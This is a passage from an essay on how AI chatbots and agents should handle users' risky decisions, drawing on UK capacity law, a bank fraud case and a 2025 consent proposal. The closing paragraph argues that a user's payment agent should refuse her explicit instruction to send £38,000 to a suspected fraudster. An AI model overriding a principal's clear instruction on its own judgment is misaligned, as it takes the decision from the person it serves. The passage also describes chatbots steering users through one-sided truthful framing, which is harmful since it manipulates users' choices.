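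A bank is a better comparison for Bev's case than a pharmacy. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), a woman had sent £700,000 abroad after fraudsters deceived her. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction and has no duty to question whether the payment is wise. Since October 2024, however, UK banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, without having to assess the customer's mental capacity.

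### Helping people decide without marking them

The four abilities in the Act are also a good guide to helping someone decide. A chatbot can use them this way without setting a pass mark:

| Ability | How a chatbot can help | How the help could become a test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Explain the main dangers and invite the user to put one in her own words | Withholding information until she gets it right |
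| Retain | Give her a short summary to keep | Making her answer without the summary |
| Use or weigh | Ask what she hopes to gain and what would make her stop | Scoring her reasons |
| Communicate | Let her choose, wait or change her mind | Treating hesitation as incapacity |

If Priya says that drinking plenty of water will prevent fainting, the chatbot should explain the point again. If she would rather not answer, she should still get the safety information. A real drawback of having no pass mark is that some users will skip every question and some will proceed without understanding the danger. But a test would wrongly fail many people and teach others to give the expected answers.

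*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) proposes a more structured version for medical consent. A patient first talks to a doctor about goals and values. The patient then discusses the treatment with a language model for as long as they like, perhaps asking questions that seemed too trivial for the doctor. The model helps them work out what their values mean for this decision, then writes the doctor a report that lists the patient's concerns and flags any sign that the patient doesn't understand, is under pressure or lacks capacity. The doctor follows up in person and makes the final check of consent.

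This is a better use of a model than letting it decide who has capacity, because a flag leads to a conversation with someone who can find out more. The model also looks for pressure, which the Act's test can miss. But a patient who knows that the model is reporting on her may stop asking the trivial questions, and it would be wrong not to tell her. Allen and colleagues also suggest that the model could build a profile of how each patient thinks and makes decisions, which would be useful for explaining things to the patient but very sensitive if it leaked. Patients should at least be able to see and correct the report before it reaches the doctor. The proposal also relies on a doctor to follow up, and most people who ask a chatbot for a fasting plan don't have a doctor involved.

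A chatbot that explains the dangers, asks the questions and interprets the answers also has many opportunities to push people towards a particular choice. It could describe Priya's fast so frighteningly that she abandons it, and both she and the company might call this an informed decision. Doctors persuade patients too, as C's did, but relatives may be in the room. Each doctor also has a limited number of patients, while a chatbot could steer millions of people in the same direction.

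Anthropic forbids Claude to manipulate users against their own interests, for instance by creating false urgency. Steering that uses only true statements is harder to detect. A useful check is whether the chatbot also explains the case for the choice it seems to disfavour. Graham should hear both that stopping lithium can bring back mania and that taking it can harm the kidneys and thyroid. He may have a good reason to want to stop, and if he shares it, the chatbot can help him explain it to his doctor.

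People can also arrange their own protection in advance. OpenAI's contact service covers only self-harm, but the same idea could work for money. Bev could set her agent to delay any payment over £5,000 for two days and notify her daughter. She would be choosing this safeguard before Stefan had given her a reason to avoid it. She would need to choose the contact carefully, though, since a warning to Joan's nephew would not help Joan.

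If Bev has not set this up, her agent should still decline to send the £38,000. It can explain how romance frauds work, suggest that she ask Stefan to meet her, give her the number of the bank's fraud team, and point out that somebody who loves her should be willing to wait until Thursday. If Stefan then says the money has to arrive tonight, she will have learned something about him that a capacity test could not have shown her.
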